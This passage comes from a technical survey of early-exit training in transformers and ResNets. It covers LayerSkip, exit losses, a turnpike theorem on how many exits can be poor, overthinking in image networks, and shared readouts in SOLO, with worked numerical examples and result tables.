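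The extra training that only the LayerSkip models received probably does not explain the improvement in their middle layers, because more ordinary training would probably have made those layers harder to read. When Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5B model from scratch on increasing amounts of text, its middle-layer perplexity rose sharply under ordinary training, even as its last-layer perplexity fell. Wei and colleagues also found that the middle layers of an ordinary model grew less similar to the output during pretraining.

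The changes at the last layer are much harder to attribute, because the exit losses, the layer dropout and the new training text could each have contributed. Llama 3 8B improved on Wikipedia but lost 6 points on MMLU and 9 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that the decline was larger in Llama 3 because it is difficult to correct such high perplexity in the lower layers while keeping the last layer accurate.

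The runs from scratch give a better comparison because the models with and without LayerSkip were trained on the same 26 billion tokens. LayerSkip again improved the earlier layers, while the last layer did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others. On a news-summary test that measures overlap with reference summaries, the full 7B model scored 0.067 with LayerSkip and 0.060 without, and both 1.5B models scored 0.063. These runs show no consistent drop in performance at the last layer, though models trained on so little text scored close to chance on some of the other tests.

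LayerSkip's best-controlled comparison is between an ordinary 24-layer model and a LayerSkip model of the same size, both fine-tuned to turn spoken-style commands into a structured form. They started from the same weights and were trained with the same data, number of steps and learning rate. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right. Halfway through the network, the ordinary model got none right, while the LayerSkip model got about 77 per cent right. At the last layer, the LayerSkip model was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 82.9 per cent compared with 85.9 per cent.

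LayerSkip's method for faster text generation also measures how often an early prediction matches the final one. The model drafts several tokens from an early exit, runs the remaining layers to check them, and keeps the drafts up to the first mismatch with the full model's predictions. In the models trained from scratch, the full model accepted about 78 per cent of the tokens drafted after layer 8. In the command task, it accepted 97.6 per cent of those drafted after layer 12. Elhoushi and colleagues give no such rates for ordinary models, so it is unclear how much of this high agreement came from LayerSkip training.

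LayerSkip's results also cannot be credited to the exit losses alone, because *Don't Drop Dropout* reports that layer dropout by itself lowers the loss at early exits.

Even in models trained with exit losses, tokens exit late under a cautious rule. *FlexEE* (Xie, Li and Kang, 2026) used LayerSkip models and let a token exit only when its top probability and its lead over the runner-up passed set thresholds, chosen so that over 99 per cent of exits would be accurate on a calibration dataset. With exits allowed from layer 8 onward, Llama 2 7B used an average of 22.8 of its 32 layers, and Llama 3 8B used 24.3.

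These averages measure where a prediction's probability passes the threshold, which may be later than where the prediction settles. For example, a prediction may settle at layer 12, but its probability may not pass the threshold until layer 22. The averages still show that most tokens could not exit safely halfway up, despite the large fall in middle-layer perplexity. Exiting early also raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.32 to 6.42.

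### Smoother change between layers

Jiang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden state and the last layer's. Aligned training raised this similarity substantially in the lower layers of both DeiT and GPT-2, so the states pointed in nearly their final direction earlier in the network.

Kapadia and colleagues tested this more directly in models whose output is a sentence vector. They trained a 12-layer model to imitate a larger one, with and without an additional term for the intermediate layers. For each layer, one part of this term is

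$$\sigma\big(10\,(0.98 - \cos(e_l,\, e_L))\big)$$

where $e_l$ is the sentence vector after layer $l$, $e_L$ is the final one, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The penalty is 0.5 when the similarity is 0.98 and close to 1 when the similarity is low. A second part, which counts for more, compares each layer with the larger model's final vector in the same way. LEAP's term is not an exit loss as defined earlier, because it does not score a prediction against a correct answer, but it trains the lower layers towards the same goal.

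After layer 7, the average similarity to the final vector was 0.215 without the term and 0.963 with it. Kapadia and colleagues stopped the computation when two successive layers had a similarity of at least 0.95. The computation stopped by layer 7 for 91.9 per cent of sentences with the term, but never before the last layer without it.

The contrast might be smaller with a different baseline. This one was trained to match each of its intermediate layers to an intermediate layer of the larger model, which can keep the lower layers from resembling the final one. DistilBERT, a smaller published model trained to match only the larger model's output, allowed 71.5 per cent of sentences to stop early without any LEAP term. However, when Kapadia and colleagues removed layer matching from their model, it still had no early exits by layer 7, so layer matching cannot be the whole explanation.

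Even when earlier vectors were very similar to the final ones, using them could change the results. At layer 7, only 8.4 of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours, on average, were among the ten found with the final vectors. Early exit lowered the ranking score by 24.7 per cent in a search task that required matching arguments, but changed it by less than 2 per cent on two other search datasets.

Shan and colleagues found no clear change in the similarity of hidden states after joint training of Llama 2. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, but only Jiang and colleagues subtracted the average state before calculating similarity. Suppose two states are (100, 1) and (100, −1), and the average state is (100, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.9998 before the subtraction and −1 after it. A large component that all states share can therefore hide the differences that distinguish one prediction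 from another. The models and training also differed, so the subtraction may not fully explain the conflicting results.

In ordinary RoBERTa, the highest probability stayed nearly flat through the lower layers and then changed sharply in the upper ones, whereas after joint training it varied more in the lower layers and rose more gradually. This makes a fixed threshold a better test of whether a prediction is ready.

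Shan and colleagues tested this with three practical exit rules, based on the top probability, the entropy or the number of successive layers that agreed. They tuned each rule to keep at least 98 per cent of the original performance. In ordinary RoBERTa, the resulting exits were far from the ideal ones and gave no real speed-up. After joint training, they were much closer to the ideal. Part of the practical benefit of joint training therefore comes from making it easier to detect when a prediction is ready, rather than from making the prediction ready earlier.

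The hidden states were still not interchangeable, even though the probabilities were smoother. When Shan and colleagues copied the last computed state of early-exiting tokens to the higher layers, their jointly trained Llama 2 did worse than the ordinary model on long sentences. In one translation, it kept repeating fragments, while the ordinary model produced a mostly readable sentence. Elbayad and colleagues had much better results with copied states, but their decoder had only six layers.

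### When the final prediction becomes weaker

If exit losses make the model's final answer worse, the intermediate layers' predictions can match it more often, and so appear to settle earlier, without improving much.

Suppose an ordinary model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly at layer 6 and 80 at layer 12. At least 20 answers must change between the two layers, so the layers agree on at most 80 questions. Now suppose an exit-trained model answers 62 correctly at layer 6 and 65 at layer 12. Its layers could agree on as many as 97 questions, even though it answers only two more questions correctly than the ordinary model at layer 6 and 15 fewer at layer 12.

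In LayerSkip's MMLU results, the last layer's accuracy advantage over the middle layer sometimes shrank mainly because the last layer got worse. In Llama 3.2 1B, the last layer was 5.4 points more accurate than the middle layer before LayerSkip training and 1.1 points less accurate afterwards. The middle layer gained only 0.1 points, while the last layer fell to the level of guessing. In Llama 2 7B, the gap narrowed from 7.1 to 2.9 points, and more than two thirds of that change came from the last layer getting worse. In Llama 3 8B, however, most of the narrowing came from a 10.5-point gain in the middle layer.

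In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) found an extreme version in looped transformers, which pass the hidden state through the same stack of layers several times. Their smaller model used eight layers four times. They trained it on Wikipedia text with a loss after either the fourth pass only or every pass. They kept the data and training length the same and repeated each run three times.

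With a loss after every pass, the model could stop after the first one and stay within 1 per cent of its four-pass perplexity. Its exits agreed closely, but the extra passes had become almost useless, and its final predictions were worse than those of the model trained only on the last pass. Perplexity after four passes was 6.04 with a loss after every pass, compared with 5.40 with a loss only on the last. In a larger model, the figures were 5.35 and 4.88.

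Sharma and Vu traced the lack of change between passes to the length of the hidden states. The output head normalises each state, so the loss at an exit depends on the state's direction and hardly on its length. In the models with a loss after every pass, the average length grew to tens of thousands. Adding an update to such a long vector barely changes its direction. Similarly, moving the end of a 10-metre line 1 metre sideways turns the line by about 6 degrees, but the same move turns a 1,000-metre line by less than a tenth of a degree.

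Adding a penalty on length lowered the smaller model's final perplexity to 5.44. Later passes improved the predictions again, and the first pass remained usable as an exit. A loss at every exit therefore does not have to make the later computation useless. The problem may be less severe in an ordinary transformer, because it does not feed its states back through the same layers.

LEAP's effect on final quality is less certain. In the main comparison, the additional term lowered agreement with human judgements of sentence similarity from 0.777 to 0.760, though the second figure was measured on the early-exit vectors. When Kapadia and colleagues added the parts of the loss one by one in a separate test, the last step raised agreement from 0.70 to 0.763. A seven-layer model trained by imitation without the LEAP term reached 0.792, so the early similarity may be partly because five more layers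 add little on this task.

In RoBERTa on MNLI, training with exit losses seems to have made the final answer readable several layers earlier. The first layer whose prediction matched the final one fell from 7.01 to 2.75 on average. A weaker final prediction cannot explain every earlier match, because the full model lost only 0.17 points of accuracy. Lucky matches are also less likely on MNLI than on the other tasks, because it has three possible answers.

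## Why would an exit loss make predictions settle early?

An exit loss after layer 8 rewards correct predictions at layer 8, so predictions there improve. Its effect in deeper networks is less obvious. A 54-layer network could use all its layers to work out its answer, or it could reach the answer as early as an 18-layer network does and change it little in the remaining layers. Püttschneider and colleagues used optimal control theory to show that, under certain assumptions, exit losses favour reaching the answer early.

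### A cost at every layer

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system over time while keeping the total penalty as low as possible. In this account, each layer is a time step, the hidden state is the system's position, and the layer's weights are the controls that move it. The final loss is a penalty at the last step, and each exit loss is a penalty along the way. With an exit loss at every layer, a network that is still wrong after 30 layers has been penalized 30 times, so the total is lowest when the network reaches a good prediction early and keeps it.

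Püttschneider and colleagues illustrate the idea with a single number $x$, which starts at 0 and follows the rule $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + w_k$, where $w_k$ is the control. Each step adds a penalty of $(x_k-2)^2 + w_k^2$, which grows with the distance from 2 and the size of the control. Staying at 0 adds 4 per step, and so does staying at 2, because that requires a control of −2. Staying at 1 adds only 2, the lowest penalty of any fixed position. The best routes therefore move quickly to about 1, stay there most of the time and leave only near the end. Economists named this pattern the turnpike, because a driver on a long journey spends most of it on the motorway.

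In a classifier, the turnpike is instead a long run of layers where the loss is close to zero. The hidden state never comes to rest there, because cross-entropy reaches zero only in the limit, as the correct class's score rises above the others without bound.

### Why the number of poor exits has a limit

The theorem uses the joint loss with the same weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, on every exit and a weight of 1 on the final prediction. It assumes exponential loss decay, meaning that some network of unlimited depth could achieve an average training loss of at most

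$$\beta \rho^k$$

at exit $k$, where $\beta$ is positive and $\rho$ is at least 0 and below 1. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the limit on the loss falls by a fifth with each block of layers.

The proof first finds a limit on the total loss. Take the first $N$ blocks of the network in the assumption. Its exit losses add up to at most $\gamma(\beta + \beta\rho + \beta\rho^2 + \dots)$, which is $\gamma\beta/(1-\rho)$ however many terms there are. Its final loss is at most $\beta$. The best possible network of that depth can do no worse. If training ends within $\delta$ of the best possible total, the trained network's total loss is at most

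$$J = \frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\rho} + \beta + \delta$$

Now suppose that $n$ exits, counting the final prediction as one of them, have a loss above some level $\varepsilon$. Each adds more than $\gamma\varepsilon$ to the total, and the other exits cannot offset this because cross-entropy is never negative. So $n\gamma\varepsilon$ cannot exceed $J$, which gives

$$n \le \frac{J}{\gamma\varepsilon}$$

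The depth $N$ does not appear in this limit. With $\beta = 2$, $\rho = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the results are:

| Exit weight $\gamma$ | Limit on the total loss, $J$ | Least cost of one poor exit, $\gamma\varepsilon$ | Most exits with a loss above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.25 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.025 | 104 |

For these values, the limit equals $20 + 4.2/\gamma$, so raising the exit weight helps a lot when it is small but very little when it is already large.

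The limit is loose. In the network described by the assumption, only the first seven exits could have a loss above 0.5, because $2 \times 0.8^7$ is 0.42. A limit of 104 is also uninformative for a network with only 54 exits. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why the number of poor exits need not grow with depth than for predicting that number in a real network.

The weight $\gamma$ also has to stay the same as the network gets deeper. If a developer instead fixes the combined weight of all the exits by setting $\gamma$ to $1/N$, the limit becomes $20 + 4.2N$, which is more than the number of exits. The training error $\delta$ must not grow with depth either, although deeper networks may be harder to train well.

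Püttschneider and colleagues proved that the assumption holds for a fully connected ResNet, provided that no two training inputs are the same. In their construction, a finite number of blocks memorises the training set, giving the correct class a score of 1 and every other class 0. Each later block at least doubles the correct class's score. With ten classes, the correct class's first three scores after memorisation are 1, 2.5 and 7, and the corresponding losses are 1.46, 0.55 and 0.008. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training would find them. There is no such proof for transformers, but the later steps of the argument do not depend on the architecture, so they would apply to a transformer if the assumption held.

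### From a low average loss to a settled prediction

If the loss on a single input is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half and must rank first. So if the loss stays below 0.69 from layer 10 onwards, the prediction has settled by layer 10.

But the theorem limits the average loss over the whole training set, which can be low even when some images are misclassified. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one wrong image might add as little as 0.000014 to the average. To guarantee that every image is classified correctly, Püttschneider and colleagues require an average loss of at most half that amount. With the values used above and $\gamma = 0.5$, about 2 million exits could fail to meet this requirement. Allowing 500 wrong images lowers the number to about 4,100. Both numbers are finite and independent of depth, but no real network is deep enough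 for them to matter.

The theorem also limits how many exits can be poor, but not where they are. A poor exit near the top counts the same as one near the bottom, but it would make predictions settle much later. A second result partly fills this gap by bounding the final loss, which can exceed the loss at any exit by at most $\delta$. If exit 20 were much better than the final prediction, setting the updates of all later blocks to zero would carry exit 20's prediction unchanged to the end and lower the total loss. This argument relies on each exit passing its state through the remaining skip connections and the output layer, which in a transformer with a shared head is equivalent to the logit lens. The result bounds only the final loss, so an exit between layer 20 and the end could still be temporarily worse.

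### What happens without exit losses

In an ordinary model, $\gamma$ is zero, so wrong predictions at intermediate layers don't add to the loss. The limit on the total loss then constrains only the final prediction, and the formula for the number of poor exits doesn't apply because it would divide by zero. A network could keep its answer unreadable until the last layer and still have the lowest possible loss.

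The theorem doesn't guarantee that predictions settle early in ordinary models, but they still may. Training produced early answers in the Llama 2 chat models even though the loss didn't require them.

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found that next-token prediction improves steadily from layer to layer in many ordinary models, including GPT-2, several generations of Llama and Mistral 7B. At each layer, they fitted a linear regression from the hidden states to the next token and measured the share of variation it failed to explain. This share fell by a nearly constant factor per layer. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and clear after about 8,000 steps, so a loss at the last layer alone was enough to produce it.

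The pattern is much weaker evidence of exponential loss decay than it seems. The regression predicts the token's number in the vocabulary, so it treats tokens 500 and 501 as close even if their meanings are unrelated. Each layer of GPT-1 multiplied the unexplained share by a factor of about 0.993, which reduces it by only 7 per cent over 12 layers. He and Su also found factors closer to 1 in larger models. Their results show that the lower layers of ordinary models contribute to prediction, but they do not show that cross-entropy falls quickly or that the top token settles.

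### Overthinking in ordinary image networks

Image networks provide more direct evidence. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) uses the term "overthinking" for cases in which a network could classify an input correctly before its last layer. Overthinking is wasteful if the later layers only confirm the answer, and destructive if they replace it with a wrong one.

In their main example, they froze an ordinary VGG-16 network and trained six small classifiers on its intermediate layers. The task was Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes of image. Since the network itself did not change, any early answers came from ordinary training. The table shows where each test image first received a correct prediction:

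| Share of the network's computation | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images first classified correctly | 24% | 15% | 14% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 25% |

The network classified more than half of the images correctly before it had done half of its computation, but it later got many of these images wrong. The full network misclassified 41 per cent of the images, and at least one earlier classifier had correctly classified some of these, amounting to 16 per cent of all images. The 16 per cent figure is somewhat inflated, because each image had six additional chances to be classified correctly.

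Kaya and colleagues found an extreme case in a network with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants during training. The network classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images normally but labelled almost every image containing a small white square as a dog. The fourth classifier still labelled 87 per cent of the images with a square correctly. Accuracy then fell to 76 per cent at the fifth, 38 per cent at the sixth and 12 per cent at the final output. Stopping at the first confident prediction brought accuracy on these images back up to 84 per cent.

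They also trained networks jointly with their exits. The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the average computation was at most a quarter of the full network's:

| Network | Exits added to a frozen ordinary network | Network and exits trained together | Full ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| MobileNet | 87.9% | 88.2% | 90.8% |
| ResNet-56 | 57.6% | 76.2% | 91.9% |
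| Wide ResNet | 67.0% | 85.2% | 94.1% |

Exit losses made little difference to VGG-16 and MobileNet, whose lower layers already supported good predictions. The two ResNets gained more than 18 points. Their residual connections may be the reason, but the networks also differ in depth and width, so the table does not isolate the cause.

Disagreement between exits can also reveal mistakes. Kaya and colleagues added up the differences between the final probabilities and those at each earlier exit, and called the result "confusion". In the frozen VGG-16, only 5.5 per cent of misclassified images had less confusion than the average correctly classified image, while 24 per cent had higher final confidence. Disagreement between exits was therefore a better warning of an error than low confidence.

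### Networks with 18, 36 and 54 blocks

To test the turnpike account, Püttschneider and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 36 and 54 blocks on CIFAR-10. Each block had two convolutional layers. They placed exits at every block with a weight of 0.02, or at every sixth block with a weight of 0.12.

The average training loss fell steeply in the lower blocks and approached zero, in a similar way at all three network depths. Accuracy on the training images levelled off near 100 per cent within 30 blocks, even in the 54-block network. When images could leave at the first exit whose confidence reached a threshold, the same threshold gave nearly the same accuracy at every network depth. In a version with the same number of features in every block, which is closer to a transformer, the curves for 36 and 54 blocks were even more alike.

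Deeper language models trained without exit losses seem to spread their work over more layers instead of finishing at the same layer and barely using the rest. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer turned the hidden state in Pythia models. In the middle layers, the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to depth, so each layer turned the state about half as far in a model with twice as many layers. In Pythia-410M, 99.6 per cent of tokens received fairly even updates throughout the middle layers. The rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly changed there. This evidence is indirect, because a state can keep turning after its top prediction has settled.

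The exit weight had roughly the effect the theorem predicts. In the 54-block network, the number of exits above a given loss was stable for weights of 0.2 or more and rose sharply as the weight approached zero. A curve of the form $A/\gamma + B$ explained between 63 and 92 per cent of the variation, depending on the loss level. The fit cannot be perfect, because the curve has no upper limit and the network has a fixed number of exits.

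At weights of 0.002 or less, the lower exits were too poor to use. Püttschneider and colleagues had raised the learning rate of the exit heads to make up for the small weight on the exit losses. If they did so throughout this test, the heads were still learning at full speed while the exit losses barely affected the layers, so the poor results would reflect the layers rather than the heads. At weights of 0.2 or more, the final prediction became noticeably worse, which fits the conflict between exits described earlier.

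Tiny ImageNet was too difficult for networks of this size to reach the turnpike. Training loss stayed above 0.1 and kept falling up to the last block. A network that needs all its layers for the final answer has none to spare for early ones, and adding exits also reduced final accuracy more on this dataset. The 54-block network reached a test accuracy of 58.3 per cent with an exit at every block and 55.9 per cent with one at every sixth, while an earlier paper by another team reported 62.4 per cent for the same architecture without exits.

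### Wrong predictions also settle

The theorem covers only training data. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose and levelled off much as training accuracy did, about 7 points lower. But the average test loss, unlike the training loss, fell and then rose, and no network had its lowest test loss at the final layer.

The increase in test loss came from images that the network ended up misclassifying, because it became more confident in the wrong class in later blocks. Suppose 7 per cent of images are wrong and the probability of their correct class falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Their contribution to the average loss rises from 0.16 to 0.48, although no prediction has changed. Test loss can therefore rise even when predictions settle early, because the wrong predictions settle too.

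On the turnpike account, exit losses don't remove wasteful overthinking and may even increase it, since a network that reaches its answer by block 20 has more unnecessary blocks above it. However, they make it possible to stop there safely. The theory also limits how much the final loss can deteriorate on training data, which makes destructive overthinking less likely there, but this limit doesn't extend to new data. Wrong predictions still had higher entropy than correct ones on average, so a strict exit threshold would keep some of them from exiting early.

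### Can the loss approach zero in language modelling?

An image of a cat nearly always has the same label, but a sentence can continue in several ways. Suppose that "She poured the tea into the" is followed by "cup" 60 per cent of the time and by "pot" 40 per cent of the time. The best possible prediction gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and its average loss is 0.67. More layers cannot reduce this loss. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the average loss at every exit stays above $\varepsilon$ however deep the network is, so the theorem's conclusion would be false. The theorem rules this case out by assuming exponential decay to zero.

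Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide the loss into these two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{uncertainty in the text} + \text{error of the model}$$

Only the model's error can fall to zero. One estimate of the uncertainty, based on the losses of many models on web text collected in August 2026, is 0.317 per byte, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334. If a token averages four bytes, that is about 1.3 per token, far above 0.5.

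The minimum loss is hard to establish exactly because it depends on how much earlier text the model can use. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, reports that in many kinds of English text, uncertainty about what comes next keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) estimates that the losses of several open models would approach values between 2.20 per token (OLMo on Wikipedia) and 3.28 (OLMo on poetry) with very long contexts. These figures include the models' own errors, so the true minimum is probably lower, but nothing suggests that it is close to zero.

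Memorisation could in principle reduce the training loss below this minimum. A long passage usually occurs only once, so a model that had memorised it could predict each next token correctly. But short contexts, such as the first word of a document, occur many times with different continuations, and a network of any depth makes the same prediction for identical inputs. This is why the proof for fully connected networks requires all inputs to be different. Large language models are also trained on most of their text only once and cannot memorise all of it.

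A natural fix is to apply the theorem only to the model's error. This error cannot be negative on average, so if it decays exponentially with depth, the same proof limits the number of exits at which it exceeds $\varepsilon$. The available evidence suggests slower decay. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla family of language models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth was roughly proportional to $1/\text{depth}$.

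With decay of this kind, the sum of the exit losses no longer has a fixed limit, but it grows very slowly. If the error at exit $k$ could be as low as $2/k$, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ as before, at most 16 exits could have an error above 0.5 in a 32-layer network, 22 in a 128-layer network and 27 in a 512-layer network. The share of poor exits would therefore still shrink as depth increases. However, the Chinchilla results come from separate models that were each trained to optimise only one prediction. A single network might not match them at every exit, because its lower layers have to support all the exits.

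A model's error may also stop falling before it reaches zero, even when the correct answer is certain. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simplified attention models to find the item in the context most similar to a query and copy its value. One layer was enough to bring the error to zero. When the task was to average the values of the two most similar items, the error fell as $1/\text{depth}$ towards a level above zero. The layers could not reliably split their attention equally between two items, so they shared an error that averaging over more layers could not remove. These models have no feed-forward networks, so a full transformer might avoid this limit.

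A token such as "cup" in the tea example can still settle early, because settling depends only on which token ranks first. But if "cup" and "pot" are nearly tied, with true probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a layer that reverses them ranks the wrong token first while its average loss is only 0.0008 above the minimum. An exit loss does very little to correct such a small error. We should therefore expect exit losses to make predictable tokens settle earlier, while nearly tied candidates may keep changing places up to the last layer.

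## Which part of the training causes the change: the loss, the shared head or the dropped layers?

LayerSkip adds exit losses, uses one output head for every layer and drops layers at random, so its results do not show how much each change contributes. Experiments that vary these changes separately suggest that exit losses alone can keep the middle layers readable, and that layer dropout alone can make early exits much better. The shared head mainly affects the format of the lower layers' states, and therefore whether the logit lens can read them. These experiments provide evidence about how well intermediate layers predict, but only indirect evidence about when predictions settle, because none of them measured settling layers.

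### Loss only, dropout only and both

Elhoushi and colleagues tested the exit losses and the layer dropout separately and together by training a 24-layer Llama model with 1.5 billion parameters from random weights. Every run lasted 50,000 steps on 32, 64 or 128 GPUs, so the models trained on about 26, 52 or 105 billion tokens. They measured perplexity on computer code after layer 12 and after the last layer.

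Layer dropout reduced the rise in middle-layer perplexity that ordinary training on more text had caused, and the exit losses prevented it.

The rise could happen without the middle layers becoming less useful. Elhoushi and colleagues note that the hidden states of different layers are close together early in training and move far apart later. A head that can decode the last layer's states may therefore also decode the middle layer's states at first, but fail to do so later. An exit loss penalizes this drift because errors at layer 12 then count towards the total loss.

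As Elhoushi and colleagues suggest, the same process may explain why the logit lens works so much worse on the middle layers of ordinary Llama 3 8B than on those of Llama 2 7B, since Llama 3 was trained on far more text. Llama 3's vocabulary is also four times as large, but that difference is too small to explain a perplexity 58 times as high.

The result for the exit losses is almost guaranteed, because the loss at layer 12 is the logarithm of the perplexity measured there. The result for layer dropout is more informative, since no term in that loss rewards a readable middle layer. But as in the 7B runs, the models with layer dropout had a higher learning rate, here twice that of the others, which could account for some of the difference.

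Jiang and colleagues' aligned training provides separate evidence that the layer where predictions settle can change without LayerSkip's dropout schedule. They added only the weighted exit losses and the shared head, and more predictions settled in the lower layers.

### Sharing a head without sharing gradients

In LayerSkip, all exits share one head, so every exit loss can change that head, and every layer has to produce states that it can decode. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the first effect and kept the second.

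They split language models into two or four modules and blocked all gradients between them. As in Wang and colleagues' isolated image modules, each module learns only from its own exit. A SOLO exit normally has two extra transformer layers and a normalisation, followed by the readout, the linear map that gives each token a score. All the exits use a read-only copy of the final readout. Only the final prediction's loss changes the original, and the copy is updated to match it one training step later. During training, only this copy carries information about the upper modules to the lower ones.

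To see what sharing changes, Yin and colleagues compared the gradient that reaches a module's output from its own exit with the one it would receive in ordinary training. Leaving out a learned scale factor, the two gradients are

$$\hat g_k = J_k^\top W_k^\top \delta_k, \qquad g_k = M_k^\top W^\top \delta$$

The first belongs to the exit and the second to ordinary training. The vectors $\delta_k$ and $\delta$ are the errors in the predicted probabilities, and $W_k$ and $W$ are the readouts. The matrix $J_k$ describes how a small change in the module's output alters the state that reaches the exit's readout, and $M_k$ does the same for the final readout. Subtracting the ordinary gradient from the exit's gives exactly the sum of three terms:

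| Term | Formula | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | $J_k^\top (W_k - W)^\top \delta_k$ | The exit uses another readout than the final prediction does |
| Residual | $J_k^\top W^\top (\delta_k - \delta)$ | The exit makes other errors than the final prediction does |
| Path | $(J_k - M_k)^\top W^\top \delta$ | The exit's few layers replace all the later modules |

Suppose each quantity is a single number, with $J_k = 1$, $W_k = 1$ and $\delta_k = 0.8$ for the exit, and $M_k = 2$, $W = 3$ and $\delta = 0.5$ for ordinary training. The exit's gradient is 0.8 and the ordinary gradient is 3. The difference of −2.2 is the sum of a readout term of −1.6, a residual term of 0.9 and a path term of −1.5. If the exit uses the final readout and its error stays the same, the readout term disappears and the exit's gradient rises to 2.4. The residual term remains because the exit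 still makes its own prediction, and the path term remains because the exit has fewer layers above the module. These two terms have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the size of a term does not show what share of the difference it causes.

In a model with 40 million parameters, the cosine similarity between the exit gradients and the ordinary gradients was 0.32 when each exit had its own fixed random readout, 0.52 when each exit trained its own readout, and 0.70 when the exits shared the final readout.

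### The rotated and random heads

A trained shared readout could help because of what it has learned or because every exit uses the same one. Yin and colleagues separated these explanations with two controls. In the first, each exit used the final readout with a different fixed rotation applied to it. Rotating a readout loses no information, but it changes the format its input must have, much as swapping the two numbers did in the earlier "cup" and "pot" example. In the second control, all the exits shared one random readout.

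The table gives the perplexity of the full 40M model's final prediction. An ordinary model of the same size reached 67.1.

| Readout at the exits | No extra layers in each exit | Two extra layers in each exit |
|---|---|---|
| Final readout, shared | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| Separate readouts, trained by each exit | 81.7 | 75.4 |
| Final readout, rotated differently for each exit | 89.4 | 77.4 |
| One random readout, shared | 104.4 | 94.6 |
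| A different random readout for each exit | 116.4 | 98.8 |

Rotating the readouts raised perplexity by 13.3 points without extra layers and by 7.4 with them. Each transformer layer adds its update to the existing state, so the format of one module's output carries over to the next. If the next exit reads a different format, its module has to convert the state. The first module has no earlier format to convert, and its gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the ordinary gradient both with and without the rotation. For the third module, the similarity was 0.84 with the shared readout and 0.61 with the rotated one.

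Exits that shared one random readout did better than exits with different random readouts, so a common format helps even if the readout has learned nothing. But replacing the shared random readout with the final one lowered perplexity by 28 points without extra layers and 25 with them. What the readout has learned therefore matters more than whether the exits share it.

Better gradient alignment cannot explain all of these gains. Without extra layers, the two random versions had almost the same cosines in every module, yet their perplexities differed by 12 points. Yin and colleagues also found that similar alignment could occur with different perplexities.

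Sharing the readout helped less in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, a model with two modules reached a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 22.3 with a shared readout and 22.7 with separate readouts. The ordinary model reached 21.6.

### Can the final head read the lower layers?

Yin and colleagues also compared the exits of a 24-layer, 1.3B SOLO model with logit-lens readings of an ordinary model. The SOLO exits gave the same top token as the ordinary model's final prediction 71 to 75 per cent of the time. The logit lens, applied to the ordinary model at matching depths, did so only 16 to 51 per cent of the time. Perplexity on a set of 27 prompts showed a similar contrast:

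| Reading | First exit | Second exit | Third exit | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLO exits | 29.4 | 28.4 | 29.0 | 27.8 |
| Logit lens on the ordinary model | 1,347 | 290 | 45.9 | 19.5 |

Both agreement rates compare a reading with the ordinary model's final prediction, and they are not settling rates. For SOLO, that prediction comes from a different model. Two separately trained models often choose different tokens, so even SOLO's last layer would sometimes disagree with the ordinary model. The two extra layers in each SOLO exit could also have computed part of the answer, whereas the logit lens adds no trained layers.

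Yin and colleagues tested whether the modules' own states had changed by bypassing the extra layers in the 40M models and applying each model's final readout directly to the modules' outputs. They compared the top token with that from a logit-lens reading of an ordinary model at the same depth. The top tokens matched about 60 to 75 per cent of the time in SOLO, but only 10 to 25 per cent before the last module in models with separate or random readouts.

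Sharing the readout therefore changed the states themselves. The exit losses did not directly require this, because they scored predictions only after the extra layers. But those layers add to the state they receive, so they have less to change if a module produces a state already close to the readout's format. This test compares intermediate readings only with one another, so it shows that the states became easier to read, but not that they already contained the final answer.

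Sharing a readout across exits does not always make the lower states readable. Yin and colleagues trained a new 40M model whose exits all used the frozen readout of a finished ordinary model, and agreement stayed at 10 to 25 per cent until the last module. When they used the frozen readout of a finished SOLO model instead, the intermediate states were readable. The readout apparently has to develop alongside modules that train with exits.

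The model with the ordinary readout still made better final predictions than the standard SOLO model, with a perplexity of 67.4 compared with 70.6. A model can therefore predict well from its last layer even when the final head cannot decode its lower layers. Someone using only the logit lens would miss any progress toward the prediction in those lower layers.

In image classification, sharing a readout gave no consistent benefit. A 50-layer ResNet with two modules reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with a shared readout and 76.3 per cent with separate ones. Yin and colleagues attribute this difference from language models to the number of possible outputs. Their language models had 26 to 85 times as many tokens as hidden-state dimensions, so the arrangement of the tokens in the readout mattered a great deal. Image classifiers have far fewer outputs relative to their width, which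 may also be why separate heads did about as well as a shared one in aligned training of image models.

Sharing may matter less in joint training than in SOLO, because in joint training the final loss also updates the lower layers.

### A combination that failed

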